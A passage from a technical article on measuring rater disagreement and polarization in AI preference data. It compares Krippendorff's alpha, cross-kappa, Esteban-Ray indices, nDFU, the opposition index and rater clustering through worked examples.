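The variances of the four example responses (4, 1, 2 and 0.5) average 1.875. Since every response has a mean of 3, the variance of all 400 ratings together is also 1.875, and alpha is about 0. Alpha doesn't show that Opposed ends has eight times the variance of Middle cluster.

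Now suppose the developer adds two responses that everyone rated 1 and two that everyone rated 5. The average variance within items halves to 0.94, because the new items have none. The variance of all the ratings rises to 2.94, because the new ratings lie at the ends of the scale. Alpha becomes $1 - 0.94/2.94$, or about 0.68, even though the ratings of the contested responses haven't changed.

This is a flaw only if someone reads alpha as a measure of controversy. Alpha is meant to show how well the labels distinguish the items from each other, and the labels in the larger dataset clearly separate terrible responses from excellent ones. Hayes and Krippendorff also require the items to be a random sample of the data whose reliability is in question, which rules out adding easy items to raise the score. But random samples from different sources will still differ in how many easy items they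 contain. A dataset that compares a strong model with a weak one should have a higher alpha than one that compares two strong models, even with the same raters and instructions.

### Alpha does not depend on who gave each label

Imagine ten raters who each vote on 100 pairs of responses. Half of the pairs split 7 to 3 in favor of A, and the other half split 3 to 7. In each pair, 42 of the 90 ordered comparisons between two raters are mismatches, so $D_o$ is 0.467. A and B are equally common overall, so $D_e$ is about 0.5, and

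$$\alpha \approx 1-\frac{0.467}{0.5} \approx 0.07.$$

In one version of this dataset, the same three raters dissent on every pair. They form a camp, and a developer who knew how one of them voted could predict the other nine votes. In another version, three raters picked at random dissent on each pair, so there are no camps. Alpha is 0.07 in both versions because the formula uses only the counts of each label within each item. Telling them apart requires comparing the raters with each other across items, which a later section covers.

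Hayes and Krippendorff regard this property as a strength. They argue that a good reliability measure should treat raters as "freely permutable", so that the result doesn't depend on which people did the work. They criticize Cohen's kappa for breaking this rule. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own labeling habits, so when one rater uses a label much more often than another, kappa can be higher than alpha even though this difference is a source of disagreement. Their argument is convincing if raters are interchangeable instruments for measuring the same thing, but for preferences, who gave each label may be the most interesting part of the data. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* lists the same property as a drawback of alpha, because the measure cannot separate systematic differences between raters from random ones.

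### Cut-offs for acceptable agreement

Researchers often judge a dataset by whether its reliability passes a fixed threshold. *Validating Automated Sentiment Analysis of Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Patient Texts* follows a common rule that accepts an alpha above 0.8 as reliable and allows tentative conclusions above 0.67. In 1977, the statisticians Landis and Koch divided kappa into bands, including "fair" (0.21 to 0.40), "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60) and "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80). They acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out, but recommended them as a useful guideline.

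Preference data rarely have an alpha close to 0.8. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) measured an alpha of 0.25 when several people compared the same AI responses. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) gives typical values of 0.3 to 0.5 for evaluations of user satisfaction or preference, and 0.2 to 0.4 for judgments of whether online comments are toxic.

This is partly due to how alpha is calculated. If A and B are equally common and raters must choose one, nominal alpha is about twice the rate of agreement between two raters, minus one. An alpha of 0.8 would require any two raters to agree 90% of the time. If four raters split 3 to 1 on every pair of responses, only half of the comparisons between raters agree, which is the rate coin tosses would produce. Alpha is then about 0, even though many developers would consider three votes out of four a clear majority.

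Wong and colleagues argue that fixed thresholds made sense when two trained graduate students labelled a balanced set of texts using detailed guidelines, but not when large and varied groups of online workers judge subjective questions. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, add that an acceptable alpha varies greatly with the task and the distance function. They also argue that high agreement is desirable when each item has one best answer, but not when the task is meant to collect people's preferences.

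Treating an agreement threshold as a target can do harm. The HelpSteer2 team raised its agreement partly by discarding outlying scores, some of which were probably sincere. Hiring raters with similar backgrounds would also raise alpha, but Braylan and colleagues warn that such a group may agree while missing problems that a more varied group would notice.

Reliability is still worth measuring, and thresholds make sense for some questions. Wong and colleagues regret that the builders of several well-known machine learning datasets, including ImageNet, never reported it. If raters check whether an answer contains a factual error, labels with an alpha of 0.25 are probably unfit for use. For preferences, a low alpha is a reason to investigate, since the instructions may be unclear. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one task's instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases,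 alpha among the three students rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on the same texts.

Comparing alpha with a threshold also requires a margin of error. Hayes and Krippendorff estimate it by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the existing data, with repeats allowed, and recalculating alpha each time. For their 40 articles, alpha was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81. They calculated a 95% chance that the true alpha was below 0.8, but only about a 1% chance that it was below 0.7. The interval accounts for chance in which articles and judgments were sampled, but not for how alpha might change with a different population of raters.

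### Rare labels

Alpha can be low even when raters nearly always agree, if one label is much more common than the others. Suppose two raters mark 100 responses as safe or unsafe. Both call 94 of them safe, and they disagree on the other six. They agree 94% of the time, but alpha is −0.03. If a single vote changes, so that both raters call one of those six responses unsafe, alpha rises to 0.26.

Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox, or the kappa paradox because it also affects Cohen's kappa and similar measures. In one of the political science tasks that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, pairs of students agreed on 90% of labels, but alpha was 0.37. In another, they agreed on only 86%, but alpha was 0.64. These figures imply that about 9% of the labels were "yes" in the first task and 26% in the second.

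Many researchers treat the low score as a defect. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends an alternative called AC1 when one outcome makes up more than 60% of cases. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, and its estimate gets smaller as one label becomes more dominant. For the two raters who split on six responses, AC1 is 0.94.

Yet alpha arguably describes those two raters correctly. Each time one of them marked a response as unsafe, the other marked it as safe. Two people who paid no attention and each marked a random 3% of responses as unsafe would also agree about 94% of the time. If the labels are meant to train a system to recognize unsafe responses, AC1's value of 0.94 is dangerously reassuring. The most useful remedy is to report agreement for each label separately and to collect more examples of the rare label. Separate reporting would show that these raters had excellent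 agreement on "safe" and none on "unsafe". *Measuring agreement among several raters* recommends reporting agreement this way for a related version of kappa.

Comparisons can have the same problem simply because of which response is labeled A. In the example with ten raters, the majority preferred A in half of the pairs and B in the other half. If the developer labeled the more popular response A in every pair, all the pairs would split 7 to 3. The raters' preferences would be the same, but $D_e$ would fall to 0.42 and alpha would drop from 0.07 to −0.11. Something similar happens when a dataset always lists the newer model's response first. A developer should randomize which response is A before calculating nominal alpha.

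### Comparing two pools of raters

Alpha measures agreement within one pool of raters, so it can't show whether other people would label the items the same way. Wong and colleagues propose having a second pool label the same items and measuring agreement between the pools, which they call cross-replication reliability. Their measure, cross-kappa, has the same form as alpha:

$$\kappa_x = 1-\frac{d_o}{d_e}.$$

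Here $d_o$ is the average distance between a label from one pool and a label from the other on the same item, and $d_e$ is the same average taken over any two items. Neither average includes comparisons within a pool.

Noise within the pools also lowers cross-kappa. If raters in each pool barely agree among themselves, they can't agree much with outsiders either. The team therefore divides by the agreement inside each pool, which it measures with a version of Cohen's kappa:

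$$\text{normalized } \kappa_x = \frac{\kappa_x}{\sqrt{\kappa_X\,\kappa_Y}}.$$

A normalized score near 1 means the second pool of raters behaves like a repeat of the first, however noisy both are. The team tested the method on four million judgments of facial expressions in videos, made by raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur.

| Emotion | Pools | Agreement within each pool | Cross-kappa | Normalized |
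|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contemplation | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.05, 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

For contentment, raters within each city agreed reasonably well, but raters in the two cities did not agree with each other. A developer with raters in only one city would have seen respectable reliability and missed this disagreement. For awe, by contrast, the low cross-kappa mostly reflects noise within both rater pools.

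Normalized scores are sensitive to small changes in agreement within the pools when that agreement is low. If agreement on contemplation in Mexico City were 0.08 instead of 0.05, the normalized score would fall from 0.90 to about 0.71. Wong and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and they say more research is needed on how the measure behaves when one label is very common. They also treat their negative values as estimation error, but in preference data a negative value can reflect real disagreement between pools. If the three constant dissenters in the earlier example formed one pool and the other seven raters formed another, the raters in each pool would agree perfectly with each other and cross-kappa would be −1.

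That example also shows the method's main limitation for finding camps. Someone has to choose the pools in advance, as with NUTMEG's groups. The method works best for a specific question, such as whether crowdworkers can stand in for experts. Wong and colleagues suggest having at least two trusted raters relabel each item in a random part of the data. If the crowdworkers agree with each other much more than the experts do, they may be copying one another or following overly simple guidelines. If they agree much less, the guidelines may be unclear, or the crowd may be more diverse.

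### When these measures are enough

Many practical decisions depend only on the amount of disagreement. A developer with time to review 500 items can choose those with the highest variance or pairwise disagreement, since careless mistakes, vague prompts and real conflicts all produce high scores, and a reader can then tell them apart. A developer who wants to know whether new guidelines helped can have similar raters label the same items under the old and new versions and compare the two alphas. If the items differed, a change in the number of easy ones could produce the whole difference.

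Measuring dispersion is also enough when there is good reason to think one answer is correct, as with factual accuracy. A wide spread of labels is then a sign that the task is hard or the raters were careless, and the obvious response is to add raters or improve the instructions. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) cautions that agreement is necessary for good labels but doesn't guarantee them, because raters can share the same misunderstanding.

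For a single comparison between two responses, the vote share and the number of raters contain all the information in the anonymous votes. For ratings on a longer scale, the developer should keep the full histogram alongside the variance, because the variance doesn't show whether the ratings form groups. Even spread has twice the variance of Near split but has no groups. This matters when, for example, the developer is deciding whether to offer users two styles of answer, which depends on whether the ratings form two groups.

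## Measuring polarization in the ratings of one response

A score meant to find opposed groups should rank Opposed ends first, because its two groups are as far apart as the scale allows. Near split should come next, because its two groups are closer together, and then Even spread, which has no separate groups. But entropy, pairwise disagreement and variance all rank Even spread above Near split. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists have proposed several scores that depend on the shape of the histogram. These scores often give conflicting results, because their designers had different ideas of what makes a population polarized.

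### The Esteban-Ray index

The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray published a widely used polarization index in 1994. They wanted a statistic that could help predict social conflict, and they thought measures of inequality missed something important. Duclos, Esteban and Ray (2004), in *Polarization*, use incomes to illustrate the problem. If differences shrink separately among the poor and among the rich, inequality falls, but the two classes become more distinct. Similarly, if the ratings in Even spread gather around 2 and 4, the variance falls from 2 to 1, but the ratings now form two groups.

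The index combines two feelings that a person may have towards others. Alienation is the sense of distance from someone with a different position, and it grows with the gap between them. Identification is the sense of belonging with people who share one's position, and it grows with the size of that group. Esteban and Ray multiply the two to get one person's antagonism towards another, and add up the antagonism over all pairs of people. If a share $p_i$ of raters gives the rating $y_i$, the index is

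$$P_a = \sum_i \sum_j p_i^{1+a}\, p_j\, |y_i - y_j|.$$

The distance $|y_i - y_j|$ is alienation, and $p_i^a$ is identification. The remaining factors, $p_i$ and $p_j$, weight each pair of ratings by how common it is. The exponent $a$ sets how much a group's size affects identification.

With $a = 1$, a rater who gave Opposed ends a 5 has an identification of 0.5, because half of the raters gave a 5. The other half are 4 points away, so the average distance to all raters is 2 points. The product is 1 for every rater, so the index is 1. A rater who gave Even spread a 5 is also 2 points from all raters on average, but only a fifth of the raters gave a 5, so the product is 0.4. Raters nearer the middle have smaller products, and averaging over all raters gives Even spread an index of 0.32.

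Esteban and Ray derived the formula from three axioms, each describing a change that should make a population more polarized:

1. A large group faces two small groups of equal size that are close to each other. The small groups merge at the point halfway between them.
2. A group lies between a large group and a smaller one, nearer to the smaller. It moves nearer still to the smaller one.
3. Two equal groups are at the ends and a third is halfway between them. People leave the middle group in equal numbers for the two ends.

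They also required that multiplying the size of every group in two populations by the same number not change which population is more polarized. Under these conditions, $a$ must be greater than 0 and at most about 1.6. In 2018, Kawada, Nakamura and Sunada corrected the first axiom, which holds only if the two merging groups are small enough compared with the large one.

The table shows why the choice within that range matters. Scores in different columns are not comparable, but the order within each column is.

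| Example | $a=0$ | $a=0.5$ | $a=1$ | $a=1.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed ends | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Near split | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Even spread | 1.60 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Middle cluster | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

When $a$ is 0, identification drops out and the index is the average distance between two random raters, another measure of dispersion. Near split and Even spread swap ranks when $a$ is about 0.51. Above about 1.4, Middle cluster ranks as more polarized than Even spread. That order is hard to defend, because no rating in Middle cluster is more than a point from the average. The axioms allow every order in the table, so a developer who chooses $a$ is deciding whether two moderate groups are more polarized than an even scatter across the scale.

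Most applied work uses $a = 1$, which is convenient for five-point ratings because the index then runs from 0 to 1. For other scales and exponents, *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the index by $2^{1+a}$ and divides by the length of the scale, so that Opposed ends always scores 1.

For a plain vote between two responses, the index adds nothing. If a share $p$ prefers A, and the two options are one unit apart, then with $a = 1$ it equals

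$$p^2(1-p) + (1-p)^2 p = p(1-p),$$

which is the variance. Polarization and dispersion can come apart only when raters have at least three ordered options.

### Ratings on a fine scale

The 1994 index puts two raters in the same group only if they give exactly the same rating, so on a 100-point scale, small differences in ratings can change the index a lot. Suppose 50 raters give a response 20 points and 50 give it 80. With $a = 1$, the index is 15. If half of each group moves one point towards the middle, to 21 and 79, each group splits in two and the index falls to 7.4, although the raters are almost exactly as divided as before.

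Duclos and his co-authors removed this jump by replacing the share of people at each point with a density, a smooth curve that shows how crowded each part of the scale is. If $f(x)$ is the density at rating $x$, the index becomes

$$P_a(f) = \int\!\!\int f(x)^{1+a} f(y)\,|y-x|\,dy\,dx.$$

A rater at 20 now also identifies with people at 21, because ratings of 20 and 21 both contribute to the density around 20. Researchers estimate this density by placing a small bump at each rating and adding the bumps. Wider bumps merge nearby ratings into one group, so researchers should report the width with the score.

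The continuous version has four axioms. Squeezing a single-peaked distribution towards its center must not raise polarization. With three separate, symmetrically arranged peaks, squeezing each outer peak must not lower polarization. With four peaks, moving the inner two outwards must raise polarization. The fourth axiom is the earlier requirement about population size.

These axioms limit $a$ to between 0.25 and 1. If every distance shrinks by a factor $\lambda$, such as one half, the density rises by a factor $1/\lambda$ and the index changes by a factor $\lambda^{1-a}$. When $a$ is above 1, the index therefore rises as people converge on the center, as it did in the table for Middle cluster, which is roughly a squeezed Even spread. A very small $a$ fails because the index then falls when an outer peak is squeezed. Identification is too weak to make up for the shorter distances inside the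 peak.

Duclos and colleagues do not recommend a single value. At the upper limit of 1, squeezing has no effect on the index, a property they did not think a good measure had to have. When they applied the index to incomes in 21 countries, it often ranked the countries differently than a standard measure of inequality did.

### When the middle empties and the score falls

A response from the discussion of variance shows another weakness in the original index. The response gets a 1 from 25 raters, a 3 from 50 and a 5 from 25. Suppose that half of the raters in the middle move to 2 and the other half to 4, which leaves 25 raters at each of 1, 2, 4 and 5. Everyone is now on one side or the other, so polarization should rise, but with $a = 1$ the index falls from 0.50 to 0.44. This happens because identification within a group grows with its size in the index. The middle group contained half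 of the raters, and after the move no rating has more than a quarter.

Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025) found reversals of the same kind in *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*. In one example, the members of a middle group move very close to the two ends, but the original index falls for every $a$ of 0.3 or more. In another, many groups gather into two tight clusters, and the index falls for every $a$ above 0.5. Esteban and Ray themselves had written that polarization must increase when a middle class disappears into rich and poor.

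The 1994 theorem showed that only this formula satisfied the axioms, but its proof allowed groups of any size above zero, including a fraction of a person. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol argue that this makes no sense in a theory about how individuals feel, because a group needs at least one member to feel anything. When they required groups to consist of whole people, many more formulas satisfied the axioms. Identification must still be a power of group size, but alienation can be any function of distance $f(d)$ that starts at zero, never falls and is convex, meaning that each extra point of distance adds at least as much as the one before. All such functions work with any $a$ up to about 1.6.

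The new proof also shows that the first axiom requires $a$ to be above 0, the second requires alienation to be convex, and the third limits which values of $a$ can go with which alienation function. A developer who disagrees with one axiom can therefore drop it and keep the others. For example, a developer might think that a rater who gave a 5 is no more alienated from a rater who gave a 1 than from one who gave a 2. Alienation would then level off at large distances, which violates only the second axiom.

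Crespo and Raventós-Pujol's main alternative squares the distance:

$$P_a^{\text{sq}} = \sum_i \sum_j p_i^{1+a}\, p_j\, (y_i - y_j)^2.$$

Squaring the distance corrects their first example for every $a$ up to 1.6, and their second for every $a$ below 1.45. The improvement is smaller on a five-point scale, where people who leave the middle can't move as close to the ends. In the example with 25, 50 and 25 raters, the score with squared distance is 1.25 both before and after the middle empties if $a = 1$, and it rises, as it should, when $a$ is below 1. The original index rises only when $a$ is below about 0.58.

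For the four example responses, the squared version with $a = 1$ gives 4, 1, 0.8 and 0.31. Near split and Even spread now swap ranks when $a$ is about 0.76. When $a$ is 0, the score is twice the variance, so variance is the special case where group size doesn't matter. Squaring adds another formula to choose from, and a developer still has to decide how much weight to give group size.

### Looking for a second peak

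Another approach is to check whether the histogram has more than one peak. Pavlopoulos and Likas (2024), in *Polarized Opinion Detection Improves the Detection of Toxic Language*, proposed a score for this called nDFU, short for normalized distance from unimodality. A histogram is unimodal if it has a single peak, so that the bars never get taller as one moves away from the tallest. The calculation has three steps:

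1. Find the tallest bar, with height $f_m$.
2. Move outwards from it in both directions, and find the largest increase from one bar to the next.
3. Divide that increase by $f_m$. If the bars never increase, the score is 0.

In Opposed ends, the bars fall from 0.5 to 0 and then rise to 0.5, so nDFU is $0.5/0.5 = 1$. Near split also scores 1. Even spread and Middle cluster score 0 because their bars never rise with distance from the tallest bar. If 80 raters give a response a 5 and 20 give it a 1, the score is $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$.

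Two details in the paper could mislead someone who implements the score. It says that uniform distributions score 1, but its procedure gives Even spread 0, and *Quantifying Polarization* (Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues, 2025) also reports 0 for uniform histograms. The printed procedure also skips the lowest rating. With 40 ratings of 1 and 60 ratings of 5, it would miss the peak at 1 and return 0 instead of the correct 0.67.

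nDFU's main limitation is that it doesn't depend on the distance between the peaks. Opposed ends and Near split get the same score, as would a response that half the raters gave a 3 and the other half a 5. nDFU correctly rises from 0.5 to 1 for the emptying middle. But two groups at neighboring ratings, such as 3 and 4, always score 0 because there is no gap between them. For the same reason, nDFU is always 0 for a vote with two options.

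Pavlopoulos and Likas used nDFU to improve the detection of toxic comments. Developers usually train toxicity classifiers on majority labels, so a post that 51% of raters find civil and 49% find very toxic counts as civil. Posts with nearly identical votes can therefore end up in opposite classes. Pavlopoulos and Likas put posts with an nDFU above a threshold into a third class, "polarized", and trained a classifier to recognize all three. They chose the threshold for each dataset using posts set aside for that purpose. To label new posts, they ignored the classifier's score for "polarized" and took whichever of "civil" and "toxic" scored higher.

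They compared the result with an ordinary two-class classifier on three datasets, using F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. The average F1 of the two classes rose from 0.71 to 0.72 on news comments and from 0.77 to 0.78 on Wikipedia comments. The third dataset, which included each rater's background and attitudes, showed a larger gain, from 0.58 to 0.64, but had only 157 test posts. The polarized posts were harder to classify. On the news comments, the two-class classifier ranked a random toxic post above a random civil one 92% of the time when nDFU was 0 and 71% of the time when it was above 0.

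It is less clear that polarization explains the gain. The news comments had about six ratings each on a four-point scale, and a third of the test posts had an nDFU above 0. With so few ratings, a single careless one can create a second peak. For example, five 1s and a stray 3 give an nDFU of 0.2, enough to put the post in the polarized class if the threshold were low. The method may have worked partly because it kept uncertain labels of all kinds out of the other two classes. The polarized class was only moderately predictable, with F1 scores between 0.46 and 0.58.

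### Two older measures of shape

Researchers have long used the bimodality coefficient, which appeared in the manual of the statistics program SAS. It is

$$BC = \frac{\gamma^2 + 1}{\kappa},$$

where $\gamma$ is skewness, a measure of how lopsided the ratings are, and $\kappa$ is kurtosis, which is high when a few ratings lie unusually far from the average and lowest when the ratings form two equal groups. Opposed ends and Near split both score 1, Even spread scores 0.59 and Middle cluster 0.5. The usual rule counts a score above about 0.55 as a sign of two or more peaks. That is the value for an even spread over a continuous scale, so a five-point Even spread passes the test despite having no peaks.

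The bimodality coefficient is worse for lopsided ratings because skewness raises it. Suppose a popular response receives 5 ratings of 1, 5 of 2, 10 of 3, 20 of 4 and 60 of 5. The histogram has one peak, at 5, and an nDFU of 0, but the coefficient is 0.76.

The political scientist Cees van der Eijk designed an agreement score for ordered scales in 2001. It divides the histogram into horizontal layers, each covering the ratings with enough raters to reach it, and checks whether the ratings in a layer are next to each other. The score is a weighted average over the layers, from −1 when raters split equally between the two ends of the scale to 1 when they all give the same rating. Di Martino and colleagues reverse and rescale it so that 0 means agreement, 0.5 an even spread and 1 maximal polarization. The four examples then score 1, 0.42, 0.5 and 0.19. Near split scores lower than Even spread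 because its groups are too close together, so a score below 0.5 doesn't rule out two clear peaks.

These differences are large enough in practice that a researcher could report that most of the same discussions were polarized or that almost none were, depending on the measure. Di Martino and colleagues estimated the political leanings of people who commented on YouTube videos about politics, and applied each measure to more than 117,000 comment sections. The bimodality coefficient was above 0.55 in 78% of them, while van der Eijk's score was above 0.5 in only 1%. A third method, Hartigan's dip test, checks whether a sample departs from a single peak by more than chance would explain. It found significant evidence of such a departure in 3%.

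### What experts call polarized

No published study appears to have used the Esteban-Ray index on raters' labels for AI responses or on the output of a reward model. The closest evidence comes from a survey about opinions, in which Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima (2021, *A New Opinion Polarization Index Developed by Integrating Expert Judgments*) asked 60 researchers who study polarization to score 15 histograms from 0 to 100. Each histogram showed 100 people's answers on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They excluded two experts who seemed to misunderstand the task.

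The team then compared the experts' average scores with several measures. The standard deviation, the square root of variance, had a typical error of 27.9 points and was too high for histograms that the experts considered only slightly polarized. The typical error was 11.4 points for van der Eijk's score and 14.3 for the Esteban-Ray index with $a = 1$. The index's errors were larger with $a = 0$ (96.2) and $a = 1.6$ (25.9), probably mostly because the team did not adjust it to the experts' range of 0 to 100. On the team's scale, the index can reach about 200 when $a$ is 0 but only 66 when $a$ is 1.6.

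Pavlopoulos and Likas tested nDFU on the same histograms and found a correlation of 0.90 with the experts' average scores. A correlation can't be compared with a typical error because differences of scale don't affect it, so the two tests don't show whether nDFU or the Esteban-Ray index fits better.

Koudenburg and colleagues also built their own index from the expert scores. It counts only pairs of people on opposite sides of the neutral point, and gives more weight to pairs that are further apart. If $n_1$ to $n_5$ are the numbers of people who chose each answer and $n$ is their total, then

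$$P = \frac{2.14\,n_2n_4 + 2.70\,(n_1n_4+n_2n_5) + 3.96\,n_1n_5}{0.0099\,n^2}.$$

The typical error was 7.6 points, but the team chose the weights to fit the same 15 histograms, so the index would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. It gives the four example responses scores of 100, 54, 46 and 14, which ranks them in the same order as the Esteban-Ray index at $a = 1$. Near split scores only slightly higher than Even spread and about half as high as Opposed ends. Experts evidently care about distance, which nDFU doesn't measure despite its high correlation.

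When asked how they had judged the histograms or defined polarization, 77% of the experts who answered mentioned clusters, 43% extreme positions, 39% distance and 16% groups of similar size. Most were political scientists, and the instructions had shown them an equal split between the two ends as an example of the maximum score of 100. Their judgments may not apply to ratings of AI responses. On an agreement scale, someone who chooses a 3 is neutral and does not oppose someone who strongly disagrees. But a rater who gives a 3 for helpfulness may mean that the answer was mediocre, and so disagree with a rater who gave it a 5.

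### The opposition index

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, point out that the bimodality coefficient and statistical tests for several peaks are unstable when an item has only about five ratings. They propose a simpler score. It divides the scale into low, middle and high ratings, with shares $P_{\text{low}}$, $P_{\text{mid}}$ and $P_{\text{high}}$, and calculates

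$$\text{Opposition} = 2\,\min(P_{\text{low}}, P_{\text{high}})\,(1-P_{\text{mid}}).$$

The first part is high only if both sides have many raters, and the second lowers the score when many raters are in the middle. On a five-point scale, ratings of 1 and 2 count as low, and 4 and 5 count as high. Opposed ends and Near split both score 1. Even spread has 40% of its ratings on each side and 20% in the middle, so it scores $2 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. Middle cluster scores 0.25.

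The index measures whether raters take opposite sides, which they can do without forming tight groups, as Even spread shows. Its value depends heavily on the cut-offs for low and high ratings. If only 1 counted as low and only 5 as high, Opposed ends would still score 1, but Near split would drop to 0 and Even spread to 0.16. If half the raters gave a response a 3 and the other half gave it a 5, it would score 0 under either set of cut-offs, because nobody rated it low.

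Zhang and Çöltekin used the index to study whether a model can predict from a text alone how people will disagree about it. In their three datasets, people had rated texts for offensiveness, hate speech or toxicity, with between four and eleven ratings per text on average. A small language model turned each text into a list of numbers, and a neural network learned to predict the disagreement from those numbers. Some versions of the network predicted the variance directly, while others predicted the whole histogram, from which the team calculated the variance.

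The predictions ranked the texts by variance moderately well. The best rank correlations were 0.39 for offensiveness, 0.45 for hate speech and 0.31 for toxicity, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. Predicting the histogram worked about as well as predicting the variance directly. All versions reached an F1 of about 0.92 at predicting whether raters would disagree at all about a text's toxicity. That score is misleadingly high, because raters disagreed on about 85% of these texts and always predicting disagreement would also give an F1 of 0.92.

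Strong opposition was harder to predict. The networks could distinguish texts with no opposition from those with a moderate amount, but when the true index was close to 1, they predicted about 0.4. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that this happened because such texts were rare in the training data, a few careless ratings can raise the index, and some opposition depends on who the raters are, which the text doesn't show.

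Part of the gap would remain even with a perfect model. Small samples sometimes split sharply by chance, so many of the highest observed scores will be too high, and a good prediction for those texts should be lower. The study does not show how much of the gap this explains, but a developer looking for highly divisive items should expect predictions from text to understate how divisive they are.

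### Choosing a measure

The table lists the measures with their scores for the four example responses. The last two rows have no scores because those measures describe a whole dataset.

| Measure | Opposed ends | Near split | Even spread | Middle cluster | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 1 | 1 | 2.32 | 1.5 | How hard is it to guess a rater's label? |
| Pairwise disagreement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.63 | How often do two labels differ? |
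| Variance | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | How far apart are the ratings, with large gaps counting most? |
| Esteban-Ray, $a=0$ | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.75 | How far apart are two raters on average? |
| Esteban-Ray, $a=1$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.25 | Are there large groups far from each other? |
| Squared distance, $a=1$ | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.31 | The same, with more weight on distance |
| nDFU | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | How prominent is a second peak? |
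| Opposition index | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.25 | Do many raters take each side, with few in the middle? |
| Koudenburg and colleagues' index | 100 | 54 | 46 | 14 | How polarized would experts call this? |
| Bimodality coefficient | 1 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.5 | Does the shape resemble two groups, if it isn't lopsided? |
| Van der Eijk's score, rescaled | 1 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.19 | Are the ratings closer to agreement or to the two ends? |
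| Krippendorff's alpha | – | – | – | – | How well do labels distinguish the items? |
| Cross-kappa | – | – | – | – | Do two chosen pools of raters agree? |

According to Starnini and colleagues, most researchers accept that polarization is lowest when everyone holds the same opinion and highest when two equal groups are at opposite ends of the scale. There is no standard order for the distributions in between, and Starnini and colleagues doubt that a single number will ever suit every purpose. A better formula will therefore not settle the disagreement over Near split and Even spread. Variance is the right choice if the developer cares about large gaps between people, and nDFU or the Esteban-Ray index with $a = 1$ is the right choice if the developer wants to know about groups.

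Measures also differ in how they treat a split into three groups. *Comparing Polarization Measures* (Esteban and Ray, 2010) distinguishes measures of polarization, which allow any number of groups, from measures of bipolarization, which treat it as a division in two. If a third of raters give a response a 1, a third a 3 and a third a 5, its Esteban-Ray index at $a = 1$ is 0.59, higher than for Near split, and its nDFU is 1. Its opposition index is only 0.44, because the middle group lowers it. A developer who might offer users several styles of answer would want to find such a response, but one looking for a dispute between two sides might not.

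When a response has many ratings, nDFU and the Esteban-Ray index work well together. A high nDFU shows that the ratings have more than one peak, and the Esteban-Ray index then ranks the responses with a high nDFU by the size of the groups and the distance between them. Calculating the index with both $a = 0.5$ and $a = 1$ shows whether the ranking changes with the choice of $a$, which no evidence from preference data yet supports.

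Graded comparisons suit the opposition index better than ratings of helpfulness do, because a tie is a true midpoint. The index is also the most practical of these scores when each item has only a few labels, although any score is then unreliable. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest assigning more raters to items that seem likely to divide people. A developer could use a first round of labels to choose those items, then wait for the additional ratings before deciding whether the ratings form groups.

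## Finding groups of raters who disagree consistently

To find groups of raters who disagree consistently, a developer has to follow the same raters across many items and check who agrees with whom. Two clear peaks in the ratings of a single response aren't enough evidence, because different raters may form the peaks on another response.

### Comparing raters two at a time

In the earlier example of ten raters who split 7 to 3 on every pair, alpha was the same whether the same three raters always dissented or a random three did each time. The correlation between two raters' votes distinguishes these cases. It is 1 if the two always agree, −1 if they always disagree, and 0 if one rater's vote gives no information about the other's. If both raters choose A and B equally often, the correlation is twice the share of votes on which they agree, minus one.

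If the same raters always dissent, two raters from the same camp have a correlation of 1 and two from different camps have a correlation of −1. Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten raters, 24 are from the same camp, so the average correlation is $(24-21)/45$, or about 0.07. If the dissenters change at random from vote to vote, any two raters agree on about 53% of the votes, and every correlation is close to 0.07. The average is the same in both cases because, like alpha, it depends only on how each vote splits, but the individual correlations differ.

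Raters with opposite tastes can still have highly correlated ratings if the responses vary a lot in quality, because nearly everyone gives a terrible response a low score. Subtracting each response's average rating before calculating the correlations removes most of this shared judgment. Correlation also doesn't depend on how strict a rater is. If one rater gives a 1 wherever another gives a 4, and a 2 wherever the other gives a 5, their correlation is 1. This is usually what a developer wants, since a harsh rater and a generous one may have the same preferences.

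### Clustering and its pitfalls

A person can read the correlations between every pair of ten raters in a table, since there are only 45, but MultiPref's 189 raters have 17,766. A clustering algorithm sorts raters into groups automatically. The best-known one, k-means, starts with $k$ group centers, assigns each rater to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its raters, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Spectral clustering starts from a table of how similar each rater is to every other, and looks for a division in which raters in different groups are mostly dissimilar.

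These algorithms return groups even when the data contain none. A developer can check for this by shuffling each item's labels among the raters who labelled it, then clustering the shuffled data the same way. Shuffling doesn't change any item's vote counts or the value of alpha, but it breaks up any camps. If the real raters don't form noticeably tighter groups than the raters in several hundred shuffled copies, the clusters are not evidence of camps.

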